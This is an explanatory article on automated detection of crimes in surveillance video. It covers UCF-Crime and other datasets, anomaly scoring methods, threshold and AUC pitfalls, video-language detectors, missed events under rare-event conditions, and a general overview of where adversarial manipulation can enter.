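# Automated detection of crimes in surveillance video: adversarial manipulation, missed events and deployment assurance

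## What crime detectors for surveillance video do, and how they fail

Automated crime detection uses software to monitor surveillance video and raise an alert when a fight, a robbery, an arson or some other abnormal activity appears. Researchers use the term abnormal activity recognition for the task of deciding whether a video shows something unusual or criminal and, if so, what kind of activity it is. They call the task video anomaly detection when the output is an anomaly score for each frame or short clip. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more abnormal. A detector consists of the model that produces the score and the threshold that determines which scores trigger an alert.

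The usual argument for crime detection software is that there are far more cameras than people to watch the footage. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) described "an unworkable ratio of cameras to human monitors" and introduced the dataset that much of the field's research still uses.

### What counts as abnormal

The UCF-Crime dataset, named after the University of Central Florida, holds 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours. Half of them show only normal activity. The other half fall into 13 classes: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accident, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. The videos are untrimmed, meaning they have not been cut down to the event, so a robbery video may mostly show normal activity in a shop. Sultani and his co-authors set aside 1,610 videos for training and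 290 for testing. The classes are uneven, with 150 videos each for robbery and road accidents but only 50 for shootings.

UCF-Crime's classes were chosen for their importance to public safety, so they include events that are not necessarily crimes, such as road accidents and police arrests. Annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak for videos and discarded any in which the anomaly was unclear. Good results on UCF-Crime are therefore weak evidence that a detector can judge ambiguous events, such as a scuffle that might be horseplay.

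Other datasets use "abnormal" much more loosely, for a bicycle on a footpath or a person running. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, objects that such labels mark what is statistically unusual, not what is dangerous. The objection also applies to a Berlin police tender described in heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin*. The tender asks for alarms when people climb fences or enter restricted areas, but also when they are "loitering or walking around for no reason".

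Detecting that something is wrong and naming the activity are separate tasks, and naming it was much harder in 2018. Sultani and his co-authors tried two methods for naming the activity, and the better one got 28.4% of videos right.

Both tasks differ from face recognition, which tries to identify people. Euro Security reported that the software in a police trial on Hamburg's Hansaplatz flags hitting, kicking and pushing and records no biometric data. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* quotes a representative of the Fraunhofer Society, the research organisation behind the Hamburg software, who envisions police seeing people in public spaces as stick figures. Both tasks also differ from weapon detection in single images, which searches one frame for an object such as a gun and so cannot detect a fistfight. This last distinction is not always clear in practice, since some activity recognition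 also works on single frames and loses the information in movement.

### From camera to response

*YUTELA* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran in the field for 170 hours on 31 CCTV cameras at a college campus, a dining and nightlife complex, a public market and an arts centre. Its account follows a feed through nearly the whole system.

The 31 cameras in this system were already in place, so the software had to work with their angles, lighting and image quality. A network carries the video to a small computer at each site, which handles seven or eight cameras. A model on that computer takes frames in batches of 30, finds the people in them, follows each person from frame to frame and reduces each body to a set of joint positions. Another model, trained on normal behaviour, gives the movement of those joints an anomaly score. An error at one stage carries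 into the later ones. If the first model does not find a person, there are no joints to score, however violent the scene.

The steps after scoring depend on the kind of anomaly. An alert about an object goes straight to a cloud service and from there to the user's device. Behaviour scores first go to a central server, which compares them with the site's history to filter out false alarms. Then a person has to look. In Hamburg, a person in the guard room of a police station decides whether the situation is dangerous before anyone is sent to the scene.

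To measure how long the system takes to raise an alert, the researchers visited each site at a busy hour and triggered each type of anomaly 15 times. The mean delay from camera to alert ranged from 6.8 seconds (for an object on the campus) to 15.4 seconds (for behaviour at the dining complex). These figures exclude the time the operator takes to decide and the time it takes to reach the scene. Crowds slow the system down. At one point in the week, the processing delay at the dining complex was 37 seconds, and the processing rate there fell as low as 3 frames per second per camera, although the cameras deliver 30. Standard accuracy figures count a correct alert as a success even if it comes too late, but *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such an alert is often unacceptable.

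These are all measurements of speed. Yao and colleagues did not test how many real incidents their system caught, because that would have required people to check and label footage from every camera.

### Two kinds of error

A detector can fail by raising no alert for an abnormal activity (a missed event, or false negative) or by raising an alert for normal activity (a false alarm, or false positive). Recall is the share of abnormal items that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The false-alarm rate is usually the share of normal items that the detector flags.

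Take five frames. Two are abnormal and score 0.9 and 0.4. Three are normal and score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The results depend on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Scores flagged | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0/3 |

Most research papers report AUC as their headline result, rather than any of these columns. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random abnormal frame scores above a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and anything lower means that the ranking is reversed. The example has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one abnormal and one normal frame, and the abnormal frame scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, even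 though at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses half the abnormal frames and flags a normal one.

It's tempting to treat 0.5 as the natural place to cut, as if the score were a probability. It usually isn't one. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (2026), from the same research group as YUTELA, stresses that detectors of this type produce uncalibrated scores, so somebody has to choose the threshold with care. The paper compares two rules for doing so. One picks the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

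F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 takes no account of normal frames that the detector correctly leaves alone. The other rule therefore adds specificity S, which is one minus the false-alarm rate:

H = 3 / (1/P + 1/R + 1/S)

In the five-frame example, F1 is higher at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.7 (0.80 against 0.67), while H is 0.75 at both. Choosing a formula to set the threshold also means deciding how many false alarms to accept in order to catch an event.

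Real detectors show the same trade-off on a larger scale. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) used UCF-Crime videos to test four vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They checked 5,909 frames by hand. Qwen2.5-VL raised the fewest alarms, flagging 25% of the frames in which the activity was visible and 6% of those in which it was not, so it missed most of what it should have caught. InstructBLIP flagged 95% and 82%, so it would raise alarms nearly all the time.

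Scoring every frame is a harsh test, though, because one correct alert may be enough for a whole fight. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67% of all 950 abnormal videos. That percentage is a fairer guide to missed events, but it is generous because it counts a video even if the flagged frame doesn't show the crime.

The choice of unit can also inflate the false alarm count. Rashidi built simple detectors from general-purpose image models and tested them on the scenes that had supplied their normal footage. Their average AUC was 0.70. With thresholds low enough to catch 90% of abnormal frames, they produced a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour. This counts every flagged frame separately, and a working product would presumably merge consecutive ones into one alert. But at ten frames per second an hour has 36,000 frames, so the alerts would still be close to continuous.

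Readers of a specification need to know what its false-alarm rate is a share of. heise online reports that the Berlin tender allows a rate of up to 25%. If that is a share of alerts, at least three in four must be genuine, which would be a demanding standard, but if it is a share of normal footage, the system would be useless. The figure doesn't limit missed events in either case.

### Rare events, unwilling subjects and silent misses

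Engineers use the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can lead to death, injury or serious damage. IEEE's *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, covers failures that could "directly result" in such harm, whereas NASA includes anything that could "cause or lead to" it. The difference matters for a tool that only advises a human operator, because its failure may lead to harm without directly causing it. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the term to the events themselves, which is easier to defend because a shooting or an arson endangers lives whether or not the software counts as safety-critical.

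Crime detection differs from most video classification, such as sorting sports clips, partly because the events are rare. They are much more common in test sets. Nearly half of the UCF-Crime test videos contain an abnormal event, and in one of the older datasets that Rashidi used, 82% of the test frames are abnormal. A street camera may go for weeks without recording an assault, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many more false alerts than true ones. On 50 normal videos, the conservative Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 0.07% of frames. At one frame per second, that is about 2.5 flagged frames an hour for one camera and one question. With a question for each of the 13 classes and 31 cameras, it would be about a thousand an hour, before any filtering by confidence. The rarity of crimes therefore creates pressure to raise the threshold, and each increase can reduce recall.

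Some people on camera want the detector to fail, and ordinary accuracy tests don't account for this. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested video classifiers on clips with small changes designed to mislead them. The model with the best accuracy on unaltered clips fell from 87% to an average of 27% under attack. The clips came from a general research collection and showed everyday human actions, so the figures don't transfer to CCTV, but they show that accuracy on clean video is no evidence of resistance to someone trying to cause an error.

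The third feature is that a miss produces no signal. An operator who checks a false alarm learns that the detector was wrong, but after a missed event the operator sees no alert, just as when nothing has happened. The software used by Cavasin and colleagues also raises no alert when a model's output is "uncertain". Under one phrasing of the question, LLaVA, another of the models they tested, gave that output for 80% of the hand-checked frames.

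A missed event can make later misses more likely. YUTELA retrains each camera's model on recent footage that the system itself has classed as normal, and it did so 101 times in the week of the trial. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an undetected incident can enter this footage and gradually become part of what the model classes as normal. They suggest user feedback as one remedy, but it should work better for false alarms, which users can see, than for misses, which someone has to discover another way.

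### Where manipulation can enter

Adversarial manipulation, in the broad sense, is any deliberate act that changes the detector's output. Research papers often mean something narrower by "adversarial attack": a small change to the pixel values, hard for a person to notice, that makes the model err. For judging a deployed system the narrow meaning leaves out too much, because every link between the street and the operator offers an opening:

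- **The scene.** People can change what there is to record, through their appearance, their movements or the light.
- **The camera.** Interference with the lens, the sensor or the direction of view degrades the picture before any software receives it.
- **The network.** Someone with access to the connection can alter, delay or replace the video on its way to the model.
- **The model and its threshold.** Altered pixel values can push a score down, and a changed setting can turn a high score into no alert.
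- **The training data.** Corrupted examples can teach a model to score certain events as normal. Where a system retrains itself on footage from a public place, everyone who walks past supplies some of that footage.
- **The operator.** A flood of false alarms can wear down the attention on which the response depends.

An attacker may aim to hide one event, or to cause so many false alarms that the owners raise the alert threshold or switch the system off. Tampering with the network or the settings requires access to the system, but anyone can alter the scene in front of the camera.

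It is often impossible to tell from the video whether a person meant to evade detection. In one failure that Sultani and colleagues published, the model misses a burglar climbing into an office through a window at night because the scene is too dark. The burglar may have chosen the dark to defeat the camera or because the office was empty, and the model's score would have been the same in either case.

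## How a video is turned into an anomaly score

The model that missed the burglar in the dark office turned short stretches of video into lists of numbers, then turned each list into a score using a rule learned from examples rather than a definition of burglary. Detectors differ mainly in the examples they learn from. Some learn only from normal footage, and others from videos each labelled as a whole as normal or abnormal. Video-language models, which take in video and text and produce text, may need no surveillance examples.

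### Models trained on normal footage

An older design needs no recordings of crimes. Developers train a network on normal footage until it can reproduce that footage well, then run it on new video and measure its error. A reconstruction model compresses a frame or clip and rebuilds it. A prediction model takes the latest frames and generates the next one, an approach that *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (2017) justifies on the grounds that normal events are predictable and abnormal ones are not. The simplest error measure is the mean squared difference between real and generated pixels:

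e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the real value of pixel i, yᵢ is the generated value and N is the number of pixels. Rescaling the errors to run from 0 to 1 gives an anomaly score.

*Anomaly Detection in Video Using Predictive Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016) shows where the error comes from. A model trained on pedestrians had to predict the movement of a small vehicle. The predicted vehicle lost detail at each step and began to look like a pedestrian, because the model had learned only pedestrian movement. The better of two versions found 35 of 40 anomalies and raised seven false alarms.

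An abnormal event doesn't always produce an obvious prediction error. In *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023), the next predicted frame did not clearly separate abnormal objects from normal ones, and the difference grew only as the model predicted further ahead. A model that receives several past frames may also predict an abnormal movement quite accurately, which keeps the error low.

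Sultani and colleagues tested two reconstruction models on UCF-Crime, and they failed in different ways. One, by Hasan and colleagues, had an AUC of 50.6%, barely better than guessing, and tended to give high scores to normal behaviour that was new to it. The other, by Lu and colleagues, reached 65.5% but also reconstructed abnormal stretches well, so it gave them low scores. UCF-Crime is hard for reconstruction models because its videos come from many places. A model for one fixed camera, like those behind YUTELA's behaviour scores, has a narrower range of normal behaviour to learn. But a shoplifter who moves like any other customer is easy to predict on any camera, and so is likely to get a low score.

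### Models trained on labels for whole videos

Sultani and his co-authors wanted to train on crimes as well, without paying people to mark the start and end of each one. They used multiple-instance learning, which trains on labels for whole videos while learning to score the segments inside them. Each video is a "bag" and its segments are "instances". A normal bag holds only normal segments. An abnormal bag holds at least one abnormal segment, but the label doesn't indicate which. Training works as follows:

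1. The software cuts each video into 32 segments of equal length that do not overlap.
2. C3D, a network already trained on other video, turns every 16-frame clip into 4,096 numbers, called features, that describe appearance and movement. The software averages the features of all clips in a segment.
3. A small three-layer network turns the averaged features into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The training program takes 30 abnormal and 30 normal videos at a time, compares their highest scores and adjusts the small network.

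The comparison in the last step uses a ranking loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L = max(0, 1 − max f(aᵢ) + max f(nᵢ))

The aᵢ are the segments of an abnormal video, the nᵢ are those of a normal one, and f is the score. If the highest score is 0.7 in the abnormal video and 0.4 in the normal one, the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training reduces the loss by raising the abnormal video's highest score and lowering the normal video's. At 0.9 and 0.1 the loss would be 0.2, and it reaches zero only at 1 and 0.

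The highest-scoring segment of an abnormal video is the best available guess at where the crime is, and in a normal video it is the most likely false alarm. Nothing confirms the guess, so if the top segment of a robbery video shows a customer at the counter, the loss still raises that segment's score. Customers also appear in normal videos, where the loss lowers their scores, and this corrects the error. In one training video that Sultani and colleagues followed, normal and abnormal segments all had high scores after 1,000 rounds of training, and the scores of the normal segments began to fall after 3,000.

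The full loss adds two terms for the abnormal video, along with a penalty on the network's weights:

λ₁ Σ (f(aᵢ) − f(aᵢ₊₁))² + λ₂ Σ f(aᵢ)

The first, a smoothness term, penalises jumps in score between neighbouring segments. The second, a sparsity term, penalises the total score, on the assumption that an anomaly usually takes up a small part of the video. For four segments scoring 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the smoothness sum is 0 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and the sparsity sum is 1.0. The weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are both 0.00008, so these terms are tiny beside a ranking loss of 0.7. They still raised AUC from 74.44% to 75.41%, perhaps because they act on every segment, while the ranking loss acts directly on only one segment per video.

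At a threshold of 0.5, the model's false-alarm rate on normal test videos was 1.9%, compared with 27.2% for Hasan's model and 3.1% for Lu's. If the 1.9% is a share of frames, the model would raise false alarms for about 68 seconds in every hour of normal footage. A model can have a low false-alarm rate without being good at detecting anomalies. A conventional classifier in the same experiment rarely raised false alarms because it gave very low scores to almost all test videos, but its AUC was 50%, no better than chance.

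### Borrowed features and the bias towards short events

Most later detectors keep this arrangement of a pretrained feature extractor and a smaller scoring network, and its limits. The scoring network receives features instead of pixels, so if the extractor gives a fight and a hug nearly the same features, they will get nearly the same score. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) adds that the widely used extractors are highly susceptible to adversarial attacks.

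Features also carry information unrelated to crime. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, compared scores on normal footage alone and found that they varied with the video's resolution and colour encoding for every detector examined. A minimal scoring network with the same features showed similar tendencies, which suggests the extractor is the source. The effect mostly cancels out in AUC because it shifts normal and abnormal frames alike. It could still matter in use, because a threshold that suits one camera may be too high for another.

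Dividing every video into 32 parts also makes the segments longer in longer videos. The average UCF-Crime video lasts about four minutes, so a segment lasts about 7.5 seconds. In an hour-long video, a segment would last almost two minutes, and averaging over it would dilute a gunshot with everything around it. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses 32 parts by default. A live feed has no end, so it can't be divided this way. *A MIL Approach for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Pereira and Maia, 2023) adapted the method to clips of fixed length, which suits a live camera better.

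Because the loss uses the maximum score in a video, only the highest-scoring segment affects training. Nafez and colleagues show this for a video in which each frame has a score. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, depends only on the highest-scoring frame. This property also weakens adversarial training, which a later section covers. It means that a model can achieve a low loss on a video of a ten-minute burglary by giving one moment a high score and the rest low scores. A detector called RTFM learns from several top-scoring segments instead. *Mixture of Experts Guided by Gaussian Splatters Matters* (2025) introduces GS-MoE, a detector designed to correct over-dependence on the most abnormal segments. GS-MoE trains separate expert networks for different categories of event.

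The sparsity term adds to the preference for short events. Twenty segments at 0.9 add 18 to the sparsity sum, while two add 1.8, so the penalty for correctly scoring the longer event is ten times as large. The effect is slight because the term's weight is so small, but the conflict between short and long events is a general one. In *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a model tuned for sudden events gives fragmented scores during long ones, while a model tuned for long events smooths sudden ones away. Their detector, DeSC, trains a separate network for each and averages the two scores. AUC was 86.2% for a single network trained to do both, 88.5% and 88.4% for the separate networks, and 89.4% for their average. However, averaging can weaken a detection that only one network makes, so an explosion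 that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other ends up at 0.5.

### Video-language models

A video-language model can classify a clip without any training on crimes. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which one model describes the video in text and a text classifier then measures how strongly the description implies each label on a list. The user can cover a new type of event by adding its name to the list.

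Many detectors apply a similar two-step method to individual frames. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) gives the standard form:

c = VLM(I), s = LLM(c)

A vision-language model turns a frame into a caption, and a language model turns the caption into a score between 0 and 1. LAVAD, an early detector of this type, runs four image question-answering models on each frame and a language model with at least 13 billion parameters, according to *EventVAD* (2025). *Probe-VAD* (2026) points out that the scoring step cannot use anything the caption omits. If the caption reads "a man stands by a shelf", the score will be low even if the frame shows him hiding a bottle under his coat.

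Other designs don't use a caption. Nafez and colleagues compare a clip's features with those of the words "normal" and "abnormal", then convert the two similarities into the probability that the clip is abnormal. Similarities of 2 to "abnormal" and 1 to "normal" give e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. This model still learns from whole-video labels, so it combines the language-based design with multiple-instance learning. *Probe-VAD* gives a model statements of increasing severity and calculates a score from the likelihood the model assigns to each.

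A model that answers yes or no in words still applies a cut-off, which the operator can't easily see or adjust. Lv and Sun (2024), in *Video Anomaly Detection and Explanation via Large Language Models*, hoped that answers in words would make thresholds unnecessary. But the models that Cavasin and colleagues tested also answered in words, and differed widely in how readily they raised an alarm.

Large models need a lot of computation, so detectors give them only some of a video's frames. Mo, Leng and Gao (2026), in *Learning to Watch*, take one frame in 16 and group the sampled frames into clips of 16 that overlap by half. At 30 frames per second, that leaves about half a second between frames. The overlap doesn't fill these gaps, because neighbouring clips reuse the same sampled frames. Their detector, Anom-π, can retrieve up to 16 more frames, from a wider stretch of video or from closer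 around one moment. In one example, an explosion was visible in a single sampled frame, and the extra frames showed smoke and debris around a stationary car.

To test whether the requests helped, Mo and colleagues replaced them with 16 extra frames chosen in advance, either evenly spaced or at random. On XD-Violence, a dataset of films and online videos, average precision (which summarises precision over all levels of recall) was 72.3% with requests, 66.0% with evenly spaced frames and 52.5% with random ones. The requests helped, but Anom-π made only about one for every four clips on UCF-Crime. They also depend on the first view, so an event that falls entirely between the sampled frames may not prompt one.

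Several other detectors use a cheaper first pass to decide where the large model should be applied:

- *MoG-VLM* (2026) samples more densely where there is motion, and analyses groups of frames only around those that already have high scores.
- *VADER* (2025) uses a separate scorer to choose the frames for further analysis.
- *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) gives every frame that it does not select a frame-level score of 0.
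- Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis*, start from the scores of an existing detector. A description of the selected frames can then lead the system to suppress scores across the whole video.

All of these save computation, but the large model may never receive the evidence that would correct a mistake in the first pass. For instance, sampling by motion can miss a theft by someone who hardly moves.

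Benschop and colleagues tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on RWF-2000, a dataset of fights and normal scenes. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 86%, and false-alarm rates from 8.5% to 24.5%. They concluded that the models showed promise for simple tasks such as fight detection but were not reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance. This conclusion applies to small models from 2025 and may not hold for larger or newer ones.

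### From clip scores to an alert

Test labels apply to single frames, so clip scores must be converted to frame scores. The simplest method is to give every frame the score of its clip, as Pereira and Maia do with 16-frame clips. Nafez and colleagues do the same, and count any score above 0.5 as abnormal.

When clips overlap, a frame can have several scores, which the software usually averages. In Anom-π, every frame of a clip judged normal gets 0. In a clip judged abnormal, frames inside the suspected event get 1 and the others get 0.5. A frame that scores 1 in one clip and 0 in another therefore averages 0.5. Mo and colleagues use 0.5 as the threshold in their illustrations, so whether that frame is flagged depends on whether a score must exceed the threshold or only reach it.

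Averaging scores over time can also hide a short event. If three consecutive clips score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, copying the scores flags the middle clip, but averaging them gives 0.43 and flags nothing. Pereira and Maia had two cameras on the same scene and got their best results by taking the higher of the two scores. This protects against a blocked view, but either camera can then cause a false alarm.

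Research papers usually don't describe any steps after the threshold. A working system also needs rules for how long the score must stay high before it alerts anyone, and for when two flagged stretches count as one event. These rules can cause additional misses. For example, insects flying in front of a lens set off false alarms in the system that Sultani and colleagues built. Requiring two seconds of high scores would remove many brief alarms of that sort, but it would also remove a half-second spike caused by a gunshot.

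### Results on UCF-Crime since 2018

The table shows AUC on unaltered test videos. The figures for detectors not described above come from comparisons by Mo and colleagues and by Abdulaziz and Bondarev.

| Detector | Year of result | Learns from | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan's reconstruction model | 2018 | Normal footage | 50.6% |
| Lu's reconstruction model | 2018 | Normal footage | 65.5% |
| Sultani's ranking model | 2018 | Whole-video labels | 75.4% |
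| UR-DMU | 2023 | Whole-video labels | 87.0% |
| VadCLIP | 2024 | Whole-video labels, with text | 88.0% |
| LAVAD | 2024 | No surveillance footage | 80.3% |
| VERA | 2025 | Whole-video labels, with a language model | 86.6% |
| π-VAD | 2025 | Whole-video labels | 90.3% |
| GS-MoE | 2025 | Whole-video labels | 91.6% |
| DeSC | 2026 | Whole-video labels, with text | 89.4% |
| Anom-π | 2026 | Whole-video labels, with a language model | 84.5% |

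Much of the improvement came from better features. Zheng and colleagues list an AUC of 84.1% for the 2018 method with features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. That is almost nine points above the original result, which GS-MoE beats by 16. But CLIP is not enough by itself. Without training on video labels, it scores only 53.2% in the comparison by Mo and colleagues.

False alarms have also fallen. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 87.2% and a false alarm rate of 0.54%, compared with a false alarm rate of 1.05% for UR-DMU.

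The ranking of the leading detectors is less certain than their precise scores imply, because the test set has only 290 videos. Abdulaziz and Bondarev drew 1,000 random samples of test videos, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference in AUC between each pair of detectors. They treated a difference as real only if the middle 95% of results excluded zero. Among detectors that used the same features, no difference of 0.4 to 0.5 points met this standard, although recent papers claim progress on margins of that size. GS-MoE did stand out among detectors with its original features. With features from another extractor, its AUC was 88.0%, and it did not differ reliably from any of the five other detectors that used those features.

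Detectors that rely on large language models still score lower than the best label-trained ones on UCF-Crime, but they can score higher when the events are unfamiliar. On UBnormal, where the test anomalies belong to categories absent from the training set, Anom-π reached 78.8% and UR-DMU only 59.9%. Street cameras will also record events that no training set contains. A high AUC on UCF-Crime doesn't guarantee that a detector can find the abnormal part of a video, since AUC is much lower when calculated without the normal videos.

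## Events missed without any attacker

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many events, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. One reason is that the normal videos in a test set inflate its AUC. Nafez and colleagues calculated AUC for seven detectors on unaltered footage, both over whole test sets and over the abnormal videos alone. On UCF-Crime, VadCLIP scored 88.0% on the whole set but 69.3% within the abnormal videos. The scores of the other six fell by between 18 and 25 points.

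### AUC within abnormal videos

The table shows five of the detectors on UCF-Crime and on ShanghaiTech, a dataset from cameras on a university campus.

| Detector | UCF-Crime, whole set | UCF-Crime, abnormal videos | ShanghaiTech, whole set | ShanghaiTech, abnormal videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | 85.7% | 63.9% | 97.2% | 64.3% |
| TEVAD | 84.9% | 60.3% | 98.1% | 67.9% |
| UMIL | 86.8% | 68.7% | 96.8% | 69.1% |
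| UR-DMU | 86.8% | 68.8% | 96.2% | 65.7% |
| VadCLIP | 88.0% | 69.3% | 97.5% | 70.2% |

An invented example shows how the gap arises. A model scores all 80 frames of a normal video 0.1 and all 20 frames of a robbery video 0.6, though only ten of those 20 frames show the robbery. Each robbery frame outranks the 80 frames of the normal video and ties with the ten normal frames in its own. A tie counts as half, so AUC across both videos is (80 + 5) / 90, or 94%, even though the model has only identified the right video and not located the robbery within it. Within the robbery video, AUC is 50%, no better than guessing.

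Software monitoring a shop counter has to tell a robbery from the same shop ten minutes earlier, with the same lighting, angle and picture quality. The 69.3% figure for abnormal videos is closer to a measure of that task, and it means that a normal frame outranks an abnormal one in about three pairs out of ten. Nafez and colleagues write that leading detectors locate the abnormal part of a video with an ability "often barely surpassing random detection". The gap between the two figures nearly disappears on UCSD Ped2, an older dataset of a pedestrian walkway where the anomalies include bicycles and small vehicles, and where VadCLIP scores 98.4% and 96.9%.

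AUC within abnormal videos does not measure the miss rate, and it may understate a detector's performance. For example, the seconds in which two people square up before a fight may count as normal, so an alert then would lower the score even though it would be welcome.

Even a high frame-level AUC doesn't rule out missed events. Suppose that 80% of abnormal frames score higher than every normal frame and the other 20% score no differently from normal ones. The AUC is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, but any threshold that keeps false alarms rare will miss the 20%. If those frames are scattered across many events, the loss may not matter much, but if they make up all of the shoplifting in the test set, the detector will miss all of the shoplifting.

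### Two incidents a day on a thousand cameras

The cost of a threshold depends on how rare the events are. As a hypothetical case, take a city with 1,000 cameras and two real incidents a day. Its detector has a recall of 0.8 and raises 0.1 false alarms per camera-hour, which is one every ten hours on each camera:

- False alarms: 1,000 × 24 × 0.1 = 2,400 a day
- Incidents detected: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 a day

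About one alert in 1,500 is genuine, and operators who see that many false alarms may stop responding to alerts. The city might want no more than 24 false alarms a day, or one per camera every six weeks. If recall stayed at 0.8, one alert in 16 would be genuine. But the direct way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, which also lowers recall.

How far recall falls when the threshold is raised depends on how the scores are spread. In a simple model, normal and abnormal clips have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, each clip lasts ten seconds and each incident fills one clip. An hour has 360 clips, so 0.1 false alarms an hour means one normal clip in 3,600 exceeds the threshold. This puts the threshold 3.45 standard deviations above the average normal score. For a recall of 0.8, the average abnormal score must be 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, or 4.29 above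 the average normal score. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 raises the threshold to 4.54, above the average abnormal score, and recall falls to 0.40.

A separation of 4.29 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of 99.9%, so the hypothetical city began with a far better detector than any in the published UCF-Crime results. The table also includes a detector with an AUC of 90%, under the same assumptions.

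| AUC | False alarms a day | Recall | Incidents missed a year, out of 730 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2,400 | 80% | 146 |
| 99.9% | 24 | 40% | 438 |
| 90% | 2,400 | 5% | about 694 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.3% | about 728 |

Real scores aren't normally distributed, and published AUC figures apply to frames, so these results are not predictions. But whatever the distribution, a city-wide system needs a threshold that almost no normal clip exceeds, and AUC mostly reflects performance at other thresholds.

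### From missed clips to missed events

Most events last longer than one clip, which gives the detector several chances. If recall for a single clip is r, the chance of missing that clip is 1 − r. If errors are independent, the chance of missing two clips is (1 − r)², and for an event that spans n clips it is:

P(missed event) = (1 − r)ⁿ

With a recall of 0.3, the detector misses 70% of events that last one clip, 17% of those that last five and 3% of those that last ten. By this calculation, even a weak detector would catch nearly every long event.

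Clips from one camera share the same angle, distance, light and people, so they are not independent. A pillar that hides a fight in one clip will probably hide it in the next. Suppose half of all fights take place in clear view, where recall per clip is 0.6, and half behind a pillar, where it is zero. Average recall is still 0.3, but over ten clips the detector catches almost every fight in clear view and none of the others. It therefore misses 50% of fights, instead of the 3% that the formula gives for independent clips. More clips help most with events that were already fairly easy to detect, and any such variation between events pushes the miss rate above the formula's answer.

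Cavasin and colleagues' results on UCF-Crime fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 25% of the frames in which a crime was visible. If its errors were independent and each abnormal video had ten such frames, it would have flagged nothing in about 6% of those videos (0.75¹⁰), but it flagged nothing in 33%. Some crimes may have been visible for only a few frames, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

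Each extra chance to detect an event is also a chance to raise a false alarm. An hour of video contains 1,200 three-second clips, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal clips will flag about 12 an hour. These errors tend to cluster too, so there may be fewer separate alerts.

### When the wording of a question sets the threshold

When a video-language model answers yes or no, the wording of the question can act as a threshold. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), from the research group behind YUTELA, measured this effect in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, without training it for the task.

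The researchers cut the test videos of ShanghaiTech and CHAD, another surveillance dataset, into separate clips of one, two or three seconds. A clip counted as abnormal if any of its frames was abnormal. The model was told to answer 1 for an anomaly and 0 for normal behaviour. The researchers tried 13 wordings of this instruction, one written by a person and 12 by other language models. They tested each wording with and without a list of the abnormal activities in the dataset, such as fighting and theft.

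| Dataset | Wording | Clip length | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | Human-written, no list | 1 s | 1.9% | 100% | 0.04 |
| ShanghaiTech | Human-written, no list | 3 s | 5.1% | 94.1% | 0.10 |
| ShanghaiTech | Best on ShanghaiTech, with list | 3 s | 53.3% | 81.2% | 0.64 |
| CHAD | Human-written, no list | 3 s | 7.8% | 98.5% | 0.14 |
| CHAD | Best on CHAD, with list | 2 s | 33.6% | 90.2% | 0.48 |
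| CHAD | Best on ShanghaiTech, with list | 3 s | 11.4% | 89.3% | 0.20 |

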